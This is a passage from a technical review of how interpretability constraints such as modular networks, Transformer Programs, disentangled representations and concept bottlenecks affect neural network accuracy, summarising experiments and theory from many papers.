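Alexander and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\epsilon$ be the distance between the data's table of values and the closest one that the network can produce, after scaling both to the same size. The network can get within $\epsilon$ only if, for every block in its hierarchy,

$$QE \le \ln R + 2\epsilon \ln D + 2\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $D$ is the number of rows or columns in the matrix, whichever is smaller. It certainly can if, for every block,

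$$QE \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{8N-12}\,\ln R$$

where $N$ now stands for the number of inputs. The network can therefore predict well if and only if entanglement is low, but "low" means very different things in the two directions. With 1,024 on/off inputs, a width of 1,000 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, an entanglement above about 79 between the two halves of the input rules out a good fit. The guarantee of a good fit requires an entanglement below about 0.000008. For comparison, a random table of values would have an entanglement of about 354. The gap is much narrower when all but the strongest $R$ patterns are weak, but for most data the theorem on its own won't settle the matter.

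The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the good fit. Suppose the label is $+1$ when an even number of inputs are on. The entanglement is zero for every split, so a network of width one can represent the rule exactly, but gradient descent usually fails to learn it when there are many inputs.

Alexander and colleagues tested whether entanglement was related to accuracy by repeatedly swapping the positions of two randomly chosen inputs in recordings of spoken words. As the number of swaps grew, average entanglement rose and the accuracy of three common types of local network fell substantially. They also did the reverse, using an algorithm to rearrange a dataset's inputs so that strongly correlated ones were close together, and this improved accuracy on several datasets.

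A predictor of performance cost should look like this condition, which compares a quantity from the data with a limit from the constraint. This shows which constraint will make the data hard to learn and roughly how much width would help. Shuffling removes no information from a recording, and a network that connects every input to every first-layer neuron would learn equally well from the shuffled version. The accuracy therefore falls because the connections are local, not because the task is harder. Local networks are not especially readable, so the theorem doesn't directly give the performance cost of a transparency constraint. But the same reasoning should apply to modules that can exchange only a few numbers, with each module's inputs taking the place of neighbouring blocks.

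### Answering questions about pictures

Visual question answering is a more realistic test. CLEVR is a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions such as "What colour is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" A neural module network answers this with a chain of small networks. One finds the large metal sphere, another moves attention to the area on its right, another finds the cube there, and the last names the colour. In the more readable versions, the modules pass each other attention masks, which highlight part of the image, so a person can look at each step. No module needs more than two masks. The questions split neatly into such steps because software built them from such steps.

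Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) compared their modular network, Stack-NMN, with earlier modular networks and with MAC, a leading non-modular network of the time, in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. Some of the modular networks learned from layouts that specify which modules each question needs.

| Network | Type | CLEVR accuracy with layouts | CLEVR accuracy without layouts |
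|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | Modular | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| PG+EE | Modular | 96.9% | Training failed |
| Stack-NMN | Modular | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| TbD-net | Modular | 99.1% | Not supported |
| MAC | Non-modular | Does not use layouts | 98.9% |

The best modular network matched MAC. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) built TbD-net using PG+EE's set of operations, but redesigned the modules so that most pass on only a single attention mask instead of a large bundle of features. This made the steps much easier to inspect, and accuracy rose. The first version scored 98.7%, and its masks showed stray attention in the background of the images. Mascharka and colleagues used this to refine the network, which raised its accuracy to 99.1%. They also report that, after training on a small amount of data with new combinations of object properties, the network beat the previous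 best result on those combinations by more than 20 percentage points.

However, the comparison is unequal because TbD-net learned from the correct layout for every training question, while MAC saw no layouts. Without layouts, the modular networks are less accurate than MAC. Stack-NMN gets 7.0% of questions wrong, over six times MAC's 1.1%. It avoids the training failures of earlier designs by running every module at every step and averaging the results with learned weights. By the end of training, it puts over 98% of the weight on one module on average. Forcing it to choose just one still lowers accuracy from 93.0% to 90.0%, so even a slight blend of modules helped accuracy.

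Stack-NMN scored lower on photographs, with 66.0% and 64.0% on two versions of a standard dataset of questions about everyday images. These scores are about 30 points below its CLEVR results, but the drop doesn't show that modularity reduces accuracy, because questions about photographs are harder for every kind of network. Hu and colleagues compared the scores only with N2NMN, which got 64.9% and 63.3%, and gave no result for a non-modular network. Stack-NMN did about as well without layouts, scoring 65.5% and 64.1%. Hu and colleagues note that these questions depend more on recognising what is in the image than on reasoning in several steps. If so, most of the difficulty lies within a single module, and splitting the task does little for accuracy or transparency. The layouts may also have been poor, because they came from an automatic grammatical analysis of the questions.

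A module doesn't necessarily do what its name describes. Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how clearly they could follow each network's steps on a scale from 1 to 4. Stack-NMN averaged 3.47 with layouts and 3.33 without, compared with 2.46 for MAC. The researchers then hid the networks' answers, half of which were right, and asked people to judge from the steps whether each answer was right. People judged correctly 62.5% of the time for Stack-NMN without layouts, 56.5% for MAC and 54.5% for Stack-NMN with layouts. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so only the first is clearly better than chance. Stack-NMN with layouts was rated the easiest to follow but was no easier to predict, and Hu and colleagues suspect that training on layouts led it to produce plausible steps that didn't reflect how it reached its answers.

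*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem more directly, using questions about pairs of photographs and about passages of text. The modules' outputs often differed from what the modules' names implied. Extra supervision of these intermediate outputs and changes to the modules' design made the outputs match the names much better and reduced accuracy only slightly. The extra labels also take work to produce, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

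### Transformers that convert into readable programs

Modular networks for CLEVR start with a set of useful operations. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead lets the model learn its own steps, but constrains it so that software can convert it into an equivalent Python program. The model keeps its information in separate named variables. Each attention head, a part that moves information between positions, reads a few of these variables and uses a simple matching rule to copy a value or count matches. The other modules are lookup tables with two inputs. Having so few inputs keeps the tables readable. If each variable has 16 possible values, a table with two inputs has 256 rows, while one with four would have 65,536.

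All these choices are discrete, so gradient descent can't search through them directly. During training, the model instead uses weighted mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens each mixture until one option remains.

Friedman and colleagues tried this on seven short algorithmic tasks. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the experiments with a wider search over model sizes and also checked how often the whole answer was right. The table shows each team's best models.

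| Task | Symbols correct, Friedman and colleagues | Symbols correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Count each symbol (histogram) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count symbols that are equally common (double histogram) | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency (Most-Freq) | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
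| Check one type of bracket (Dyck-1) | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check two types of bracket (Dyck-2) | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |

In the original experiments, which used sequences of at most 8 symbols (16 for the bracket tasks), the constrained models exceeded 99% accuracy on five of the seven tasks. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, but not on the two histogram tasks, where the constrained model's built-in counting operation probably helped. When Friedman and colleagues used longer sequences and more kinds of symbol, both types of model got worse, the constrained ones much faster. In the hardest setting, with up to 16 symbols from a vocabulary of 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

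A lack of factorisability can't explain all of this, because reversing a sequence is about as factorisable as a task can be. A correct program finds the length of the sequence, subtracts the current position, and copies the symbol at the resulting position. It needs two layers with one attention head each, and no step takes more than two inputs. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer model of the right form on the larger version of this task, and it got only 23% to 24% of symbols right in three runs. When they set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, the runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. The constrained model could therefore represent the solution, but training didn't find it without that help.

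Models lose more accuracy when they move from mixtures to single options. Lee and colleagues trained models to add numbers of one or two digits. Partway through training, one model got 90.5% of whole answers right while it was still using mixtures. When they converted that model into a program, the program got only 14.2% right. Further training towards discrete choices raised this to 56.1%, still far below the earlier peak. In another experiment, five models that differed only in their random seed learned the double histogram task almost perfectly before the choices became discrete. Four of them then got worse, and the final scores ranged from 32% to 100%.

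Better training examples recovered some of the lost performance. Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of different lengths appeared, then added attention heads and adjusted the length of training. Together, these changes raised the share of addition answers that were entirely correct from 2.7% to 76.3%. Much of the original shortfall was therefore avoidable without changing the constraint.

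Most-Freq is a more ambiguous case. A program has to count every symbol, sort the symbols by frequency, and break ties by which came first. The correct program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand does the sorting with one lookup table covering all the counts. The table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ is the number of different symbols. It has about 260,000 entries for length 8 with 6 symbols, and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for length 16 with 16 symbols. But Lee and colleagues don't claim that their program is the smallest solution. Ordinary sorting methods compare only two items at a time, so the task has a low maximum arity if "less than" is available as a step.

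Transformer Programs have no simple way to express "less than", because an attention head can match each query value to only one key value. The problem may be this mismatch between the steps the task needs and those the constraint allows. But when Friedman and colleagues let heads match several key values in preliminary experiments, accuracy was similar and the programs were harder to read. Adding the missing operation was apparently not enough, which again points to training as a cause.

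*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) provides evidence for the opposite view. It gave the model two more flexible kinds of attention and a new training method for sharpening its choices, and accuracy on Most-Freq rose from 76.4% to 80.8%. The two kinds of attention alone raised accuracy to 78.6%, while the training method alone lowered it to 73.6%. This suggests that the original operations were too limited. However, the differences are small, and Lee and colleagues' own version of Adaptive Transformer Programs averaged 65.0%, compared with 81.8% for the original design. Lai-Dang and colleagues report a larger gain on the double histogram task, from 66.8% to 91.8%, but the original design had reached 98.4% on that task in its developers' own tests.

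Training problems probably explain most of the gap on reversal and addition, and on Most-Freq the limited set of operations may add to them. Factorisability is therefore a better guide to what a constrained model could achieve than to what it will achieve after training. When training fails to find the simple solution, the model is also less transparent. Lee and colleagues examined frequency-ranking programs of more than 2,000 lines, and could trace individual mistakes but could not work out the overall algorithm.

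Constrained models do much better on ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues' program found the names of people, places and organisations in news stories with an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer (F1 accounts for both missed names and false alarms). They also tested four ways of classifying sentences.

| Classification task | Word counts only | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
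|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The ordinary transformers were small and had no pretraining beyond a standard set of word vectors, so they were far from the best unconstrained models. Even so, the results fit the idea of factorisability. The constrained program loses nothing on film reviews and subjectivity, where a model that ignores word order and adds up the evidence from each word does about as well as the transformer. The program falls furthest behind, by 3 points, on identifying the type of question. Word order matters most on that task, and the transformer beats the word-count model by 13.8 points.

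## When is it better to share features than to keep them separate?

Even when a task divides clearly into parts, those parts may all need the same features. For example, finding pedestrians and estimating distances both involve detecting edges, so separate modules would each have to learn the same edge detectors. Feature sharing, in which several tasks or parts of a task use the same internal features, avoids this duplication and lets training on one part improve another. But it also causes interference. An update that helps one part can harm another, and parts that use the same neurons at the same time can disturb each other.

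Keeping features separate should reduce performance most when the parts have much in common and capacity or training data are scarce. It may improve performance when the parts conflict. Experiments broadly support this, but it is hard to tell in advance which tasks will conflict, and tasks that look alike don't always help each other.

### Learning quickly or working in parallel

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated drone with two inputs, a GPS location and a camera image, and two outputs, a position in the image and a type of object. Each pairing of an input with an output is a task, so there are four tasks. A network can share features by encoding each input once, which takes two groups of hidden neurons, or keep the tasks separate by encoding each input again for each output, which takes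 four. With ten inputs and ten outputs, sharing would take 10 groups and keeping the tasks separate would take 100.

Sharing features speeds up learning because training on one task improves input features that another task also uses. But the network then can't do two tasks in one pass. Suppose it has to turn the GPS location into a position and the camera image into an object type. Both outputs are switched on and each input feeds both, so each input also affects the output meant for the other. Separate features prevent this interference. Musslick's team had found the trade-off in shallow networks, and Ravi and colleagues report that it also arises in deep ones. Training on one task at a time tends to produce shared features, while training on several at once tends to produce separate ones.

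Whether sharing features is better depends on the penalty for doing the tasks one after another. In Ravi and colleagues' set-up, working serially divides the reward by $1+c$. If $c$ is 0.2, a network that shares features and works serially earns as much at 90% accuracy as a network with separate features does at 75%. The network with separate features learns more slowly and earns more only once it passes 75%, so sharing is better when training is short and separation is better when it is long.

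### Which tasks gain from joint training

Even when tasks don't have to run in parallel, training them jointly can help or hurt. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, using about four million images from scans of some 600 buildings. The five tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating surface normals (the direction each surface faces), finding keypoints and finding edges. They trained a network for every combination of tasks and compared its loss with that of separate networks. The table gives the averages for their smaller type of network.

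| Tasks in the shared network | Compared with separate networks of the same size | Compared with separate networks using the same total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56% worse | 1.15% worse |
| 3 | 7.23% worse | 4.23% better |
| 4 | 10.69% worse | 4.86% better |
| 5 | 19.00% worse | 0.34% better |

Five separate full-size networks clearly beat one shared network, but they use five times as much compute per image. At equal compute, the shared network is slightly better on three or more tasks. A comparison that ignores compute could therefore make separation look like a large improvement when it is a small loss.

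Capacity also affected which tasks worked well together. At equal compute, training in pairs raised the loss by 1.15% on average in the smaller networks but lowered it by 13.54% in the larger ones. Much of that gain came from pairing tasks with surface normals, which improved keypoints by 89% and edges by 72%. A pair's result in the small networks had almost no correlation with its result in the large ones (0.08). When Standley and colleagues cut the training set to 200,000 images, most tasks did worse with a partner than alone, and the average gain fell to 2.6%. This contradicts the common assumption that sharing helps most when data are scarce.

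Similarity between tasks didn't predict the gains well either. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, yet in the small networks this pair did 0.54% worse together than apart, while surface normals and edges did 3.95% better. In a second set of tasks, though, four similar three-dimensional ones mostly helped each other. The benefit could also be one-sided, as surface normals improved their partner task in 15 of 16 cases but tended to get worse themselves. The researchers left out error bars because the test set was large, but a large test set doesn't account for the randomness of training, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

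The best arrangement usually fell between one shared network and five separate ones. In the small-network experiments, a well-chosen grouping of tasks used half the compute of five separate networks and still had a lower loss. With the full budget, the best solution used five networks, one for each prediction, but three of them were trained on three tasks each. The extra tasks improved the features during training, and their outputs could be discarded afterward. A modular system might also keep its parts separate in use and still get some of the benefits of joint training. However, each part would contain features for tasks it no longer performs, which could make it harder to interpret.

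### Learning one task after another

Interference can be more serious when a network learns tasks in sequence, because nothing in the second task's training protects what the network learned from the first. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained networks on task A, then task B, then task A again. In each task, the network sees one of six plants and must give that plant's position on a dial in summer or winter. Within a task, the summer and winter positions differ by the same angle for every plant. Task B has new plants, and its angle is the same as task A's, slightly different ("near") or very different ("far").

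One network had a single group of 50 recurrent units, which are neurons that feed their output back into the group. The other had two modules of 25 units, one for each task, and a shared output layer. Since units connect only within their module, the modular network had 1,250 recurrent weights instead of 2,500. The researchers ran both networks on 305 training schedules from an earlier experiment with people, and repeated this with five scales of initial weights.

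The scale matters because a network with large initial weights can learn a task while barely changing its internal features, and its activity varies in many dimensions. A network with small initial weights has to build its features during training, and its activity varies in only a few dimensions. With large initial weights, the single and modular networks performed about equally well. With small initial weights, the single network still learned both tasks, but learning a far task B made it worse at task A, and its answers shifted towards task B's angle. The modular network stayed accurate on task A in all conditions. It also represented the two tasks in more distinct directions the more their angles differed, whereas the single network's representations overlapped more.

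Modularity therefore helped mainly when the network's activity had few dimensions and the tasks conflicted, and it did no clear harm elsewhere. But both networks could master both tasks easily, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a loss of capacity. The modular network also had an advantage because task identity determined which module received each input, so it didn't have to learn how to separate the tasks. Korte and colleagues point out that the scale of the initial weights affects optimisation as well as dimensionality, so they can't attribute the difference to dimensionality alone. They also leave open whether the difference would persist over longer and more varied sequences of tasks.

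### When extreme values occur together

The same choice arises within a single task, where a network can give each variable its own neurons or let neurons respond to mixtures of variables. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu, et al., 2024) shows that, for one type of network, this depends on whether the variables' extreme values occur together rather than on whether the variables are independent.

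The network encodes variables $s$ as neural activity $z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}}$, and a second linear step must recover $s$ exactly from $z$. Activity can't be negative, as in a network of ReLU neurons. The best code that meets these conditions is the one that uses the least energy, defined as the average of $\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on large weights.

Because activity can't be negative, each neuron needs a constant offset that lifts its lowest value to zero. Suppose two uncorrelated variables range from $-1$ to 1. Two separate neurons each need an offset of 1, and since energy grows with the square of the offset, the offsets add $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the energy. A neuron that responds to the sum of the variables needs an offset of 2 if both are ever at $-1$ together, which adds 4. But if the sum never falls below $-1$, the neuron needs an offset of only 1, which adds 1. The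 rest of the energy is the same in each case, so mixing saves energy only when the two lowest values don't coincide. A neuron can also respond to the difference between the variables or to any other weighted mixture, so the other combinations of their extreme values matter too.

For two variables, Dorrell and colleagues' exact condition is that separate neurons are best if every mixture with nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfies

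$$\Big(\min_i\,(w_1 s_1^{(i)} + w_2 s_2^{(i)})\Big)^2 + 2w_1w_2\,\langle s_1 s_2\rangle \;>\; (w_1 m_1)^2 + (w_2 m_2)^2$$

Here $i$ indexes the data points, each variable has its mean subtracted, $\langle s_1 s_2\rangle$ is the average product of the two variables, and $m_j$ is the distance from the mean of variable $j$ to the nearer end of its range. The two small datasets below show how much the result can differ from what correlation suggests.

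| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Points | $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ nine times each, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ once each | Every pair of values from $-1$, 0 and 1 once, except $(1,1)$ |
| Correlation | 0.8 | $-0.23$ |
| Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ |
| Left side of the condition | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| Right side of the condition | 2 | 1.53 |
| Best code | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |

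In dataset A, the variables usually agree, but all four corners occur. The left side is larger than the right by at least $0.4\,|w_1w_2|$ for any mixture, so separation is best despite the strong correlation. In dataset B, the variables are only weakly related, but they are never both at their maximum. This violates one condition, which is enough to make mixing better. Adding the missing point $(1,1)$ would make the variables independent, and separate neurons would then be best.

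Nonlinear networks follow a similar pattern. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on images with a single bright pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where in that region it was. When the training images included every combination of region and position within it, the network used separate neurons for the two answers. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused much more mixing than removing those along the diagonal or adding correlations that left the corners in place. In another experiment, a recurrent network tracked its own position and its distance from a reward. It used separate neurons for the two even when the reward was in one of two fixed places in most rooms, and began to mix them only when this was true of every room.

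The theory suggests that a separation constraint should have no effect on an efficient non-negative network if all the extreme combinations of the variables occur, because the network will separate them anyway. If some combinations are missing, separation takes more energy, but in this model it loses no accuracy because both codes recover the variables exactly. These conclusions depend on the theory's assumptions. The bright-pixel network did not separate its two answers without the limits on energy and negative activity, and ordinary training rarely penalises activity. In the theory, a single rare data point can also determine whether the variables are separated, whereas a network that is allowed small errors is unaffected by combinations that almost never occur.

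### What the disentanglement experiments found

Researchers hoped that disentanglement would make later tasks easier to learn. Most early experiments used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. These experiments added a penalty that pushes the numbers towards statistical independence.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that independence isn't enough to identify the true factors. Suppose two independent factors follow bell curves of equal width. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and can generate exactly the same images, but each mixes both factors. The theorem covers independent factors with any distribution. Without labels, a method can find the true factors only if it makes further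 assumptions that suit the data.

They then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. More disentangled models also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples for a simple later task, reading the true factors back from the model's numbers. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, came to the same conclusion.

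Disentangled representations did help on a harder task. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) introduced puzzles in which a network sees a three-by-three grid of images with one missing and must choose the missing image from six candidates. The study trained 3,600 puzzle solvers on 360 representations. Solvers with more disentangled representations were more accurate for about the first 20,000 training steps (640,000 puzzles). By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, which depended more on how much information about the image the representation had kept. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on one of the two image datasets and also found a benefit only with few samples. Separating the factors can therefore reduce the training data needed,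 but a solver with enough data learns to use entangled factors.

All these datasets contained every combination of factors equally often. Real factors are often correlated, as height and foot length are. A model that represents each with its own number and treats the two as independent will generate tall people with tiny feet, who don't appear in the data. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that a model with this independence assumption can match the distribution of such data perfectly only if it entangles the factors. Here disentanglement reduces performance because the model combines separate units with a false assumption about how their values are distributed.

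They also trained 4,260 models, many of them on data with an artificial correlation between two factors. In one set of images, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle and scored how hard it was to separate the two in the model's representation. The score was 0.08 without a correlation, 0.13 with a weak one and 0.38 with the strongest, compared with about 0.09 for pairs of unlinked factors. A correction that used 100 labelled images reduced the highest score to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked better and often gave perfect disentanglement. The strongest correlation also removed some extreme combinations from the data, such as large objects at small angles. Dorrell and colleagues' theory would predict mixing from these missing combinations alone, so we can't tell from these results whether they or the correlation did more to entangle the factors.

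*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that penalising all shared information between two parts of a representation lowers performance when the attributes they encode are correlated, even with full labels. The parts can't be independent and also describe their attributes accurately. A weaker penalty, which requires independence only once the attribute's value is known, gave disentangled representations that were robust to changes in the correlation. Developers can therefore avoid some of the performance loss by choosing a more suitable definition of separation.

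Disentanglement was also expected to help models generalise to new combinations, such as a blue cube after training on blue spheres and red cubes. Montero's team tested this in 2021 and found little support for it. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) reports that Montero's team and a later study by Xu's team both found no correlation, or even a negative one, between disentanglement in variational autoencoders and this kind of generalisation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes a 2024 result from Montero's team in which highly disentangled models still failed when the factors interacted. Conversely, a model from Träuble and colleagues entangled size and angle but could still rebuild images with combinations it had never seen. Separate units thus seem neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of generalisation. The question is still open, since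 *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that Montero's team studied only unsupervised models and models that represent each object separately.

### Separate directions in mixed neurons

The disentanglement experiments mostly tested whether each factor had its own unit, but features can be separate without having their own neurons. When two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, switching off either neuron damages both features. Each feature still has its own subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity, so a researcher can remove one feature without damaging the other.

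Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this in recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of a network such that removing one impaired only the first of two tasks and removing the other impaired only the second. They searched first among groups of neurons, then among directions found by rotating the neuron axes, and finally among directions that needn't be at right angles. A score of 0 means they found no separation. The table compares networks that use the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, with networks that use tanh, which gives values between $-1$ and 1.

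| Activation function | Groups of neurons | Rotated directions | General linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined only the neurons would have concluded that the tanh network was not modular. The difference between the two networks fits Dorrell and colleagues' theory, which assumes non-negative activity. Softplus activations are never negative, but tanh activations can be, so there is less reason to expect features to align with neurons in tanh networks.

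Saha and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style in Swin-Base, an image model. In the best style subspace, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16.1 times as often as in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 when the researchers allowed only rotations and 1.1 when they could only sort neurons into groups. Syntax and meaning separated similarly in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The main exception was ResNet, a family of image models in which style was hard to isolate by any of these methods. For the image and language models, the researchers tested which examples were close together in each subspace. They did not test the effect of removing the subspaces, so it is less certain that the models use them separately.

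Part of the performance lost by making neurons monosemantic may therefore come from requiring each neuron to represent a separate feature. Where a network's activity passes only through linear steps, the neighbouring weights can undo a rotation that lines up features with neurons, so the computation stays the same. Where each neuron has its own nonlinear function, the same rotation changes the computation, and the network may need more neurons to do the same work. A constraint that required only separate subspaces would avoid this loss, but anyone interpreting the network would need to know the right directions, and the constraint would not help with superposition. Saha and colleagues analysed finished networks, so they didn't measure how much either kind of constraint would reduce performance.

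In larger language models, some of the separation does appear in single neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% in other domains. The much weaker GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

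Syntax and meaning would both fall under language in this scheme, so the two studies don't conflict. Broad domains may have largely separate neurons while finer distinctions within them exist only as directions. If so, capable models already separate broad domains to a large extent, and a constraint that enforces this separation should reduce performance only a little. Han and colleagues cite one result consistent with this, from AlKhamissi's team, who trained a mixture-of-experts model so that its sub-networks specialised in brain-like domains. The model became easier to interpret and steer, and its reasoning performance did not decline.

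## When does routing a prediction through named concepts lose nothing?

Most of the constraints discussed so far restrict how a network arranges its features, but the network still learns those features in training. In a concept bottleneck, people choose the features, so in principle the model can't use anything in the input that the named concepts leave out.

Routing a prediction through named concepts loses nothing if the concepts capture all the information in the input that helps predict the answer, and the model can score them accurately. Concept bottlenecks match the accuracy of ordinary networks on some image tasks that nearly meet both conditions. On other image tasks, a strict bottleneck has reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Many reported drops are smaller, partly because concept scores often carry information that has little to do with the concepts' names.

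### Three ways to train a bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of training a bottleneck's two parts, the concept scorer $\phi$ and the final step $\psi$, on inputs $x$ with concept labels $c$ and answers $y$.

Independent training fits $\phi$ to the concept labels and $\psi$ to the true concepts, so $\psi$ never encounters $\phi$'s mistakes until the model is in use. Sequential training fits $\phi$ first and then trains $\psi$ on its scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

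$$L_Y(\psi(\phi(x)),\,y) + \lambda\,L_C(\phi(x),\,c)$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, $L_C$ is the loss on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With $\lambda$ near zero this is an ordinary network, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is equivalent to sequential training.

Suppose $\phi$ often mistakes a shadow on a knee X-ray for a bone spur. After independent training, $\psi$ treats every spur score as correct. Sequential training can teach $\psi$ to give the score less weight. Joint training can also change the score itself, for instance by raising it when the knee looks badly damaged for some other reason. The grades may then improve, but the score no longer measures only spurs.

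### The information that concepts leave out

Concept completeness is how much of what the input says about the answer is contained in the named concepts. Write $H(Y\mid C)$ for the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ that remains once you know the concepts $C$. The information that the concepts leave out is

$$I(Y;X\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X,C)$$

which is how much the uncertainty would fall if you could also see the input $X$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats a concept set as complete when this quantity is close to zero.

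The link to performance follows from the definition of log loss. A model that sees the whole input can at best reach an average loss of $H(Y\mid X)$. A model that sees only the concept scores $\hat C$ can at best reach $H(Y\mid \hat C)$. Since the scores are a function of the input, the difference is

$$H(Y\mid \hat C) - H(Y\mid X) = I(Y;X\mid \hat C)$$

Suppose the bottleneck is strict, meaning it passes on only whether each concept is present. If the model predicts every concept perfectly, $\hat C$ equals $C$ and the difference is exactly $I(Y;X\mid C)$. If it makes mistakes, the difference is usually larger. Missing information affects accuracy less often than log loss, because it lowers accuracy only when it would have changed the model's best guess.

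For example, four equally common bird species might each have a different combination of wing colour (red or blue) and beak shape (curved or straight). A clear photograph would be enough to identify the species.

| Concepts in the list | Information left out | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wing colour and beak shape | 0 bits | 100% |
| Wing colour only | 1 bit | 50% |
| Neither | 2 bits | 25% |

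Even with the complete list, the model reaches 100% accuracy only if it recognises both concepts every time. If it gets each one right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it names the right species 81% of the time. Under the same assumption, a model that is 99% accurate on each of 27 concepts gets all 27 right only 76% of the time.

### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two tasks. In the first, the model grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as joint narrowing. In the second, it identifies 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

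| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, all three bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list should be nearly complete. The bottlenecks also needed far fewer X-rays to reach the ordinary network's accuracy.

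On birds, the bottlenecks did worse than the ordinary network because they had difficulty predicting the concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same 112 labels, set by majority vote, and these labels alone are enough to identify the species. But the independent and sequential models got 3.4% of them wrong, or nearly four per photograph. Joint training, which can alter the concepts to suit the task, reduced the gap to the ordinary network from at least 6.5 points to 2.4.

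The last row of the table is a fairer baseline, because the bottlenecks learned from concept labels that the ordinary network never saw. When Koh and colleagues trained the ordinary network to predict these labels as a second task, it improved on both datasets. The joint model's advantage over this improved network on X-rays is within the variation between training runs, and its deficit on birds grows to 3.7 points.

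### Removing concepts on purpose

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared full and shortened concept lists for the same bird photographs and for a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. The table's last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier given the true concepts instead of an image.

| Task | Concepts | Ordinary network | Strict bottleneck | True concepts only |
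|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 100% |
| Birds | 22 | 64.8% | 47.9% | 84.9% |
| Animals | 85 | 92.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
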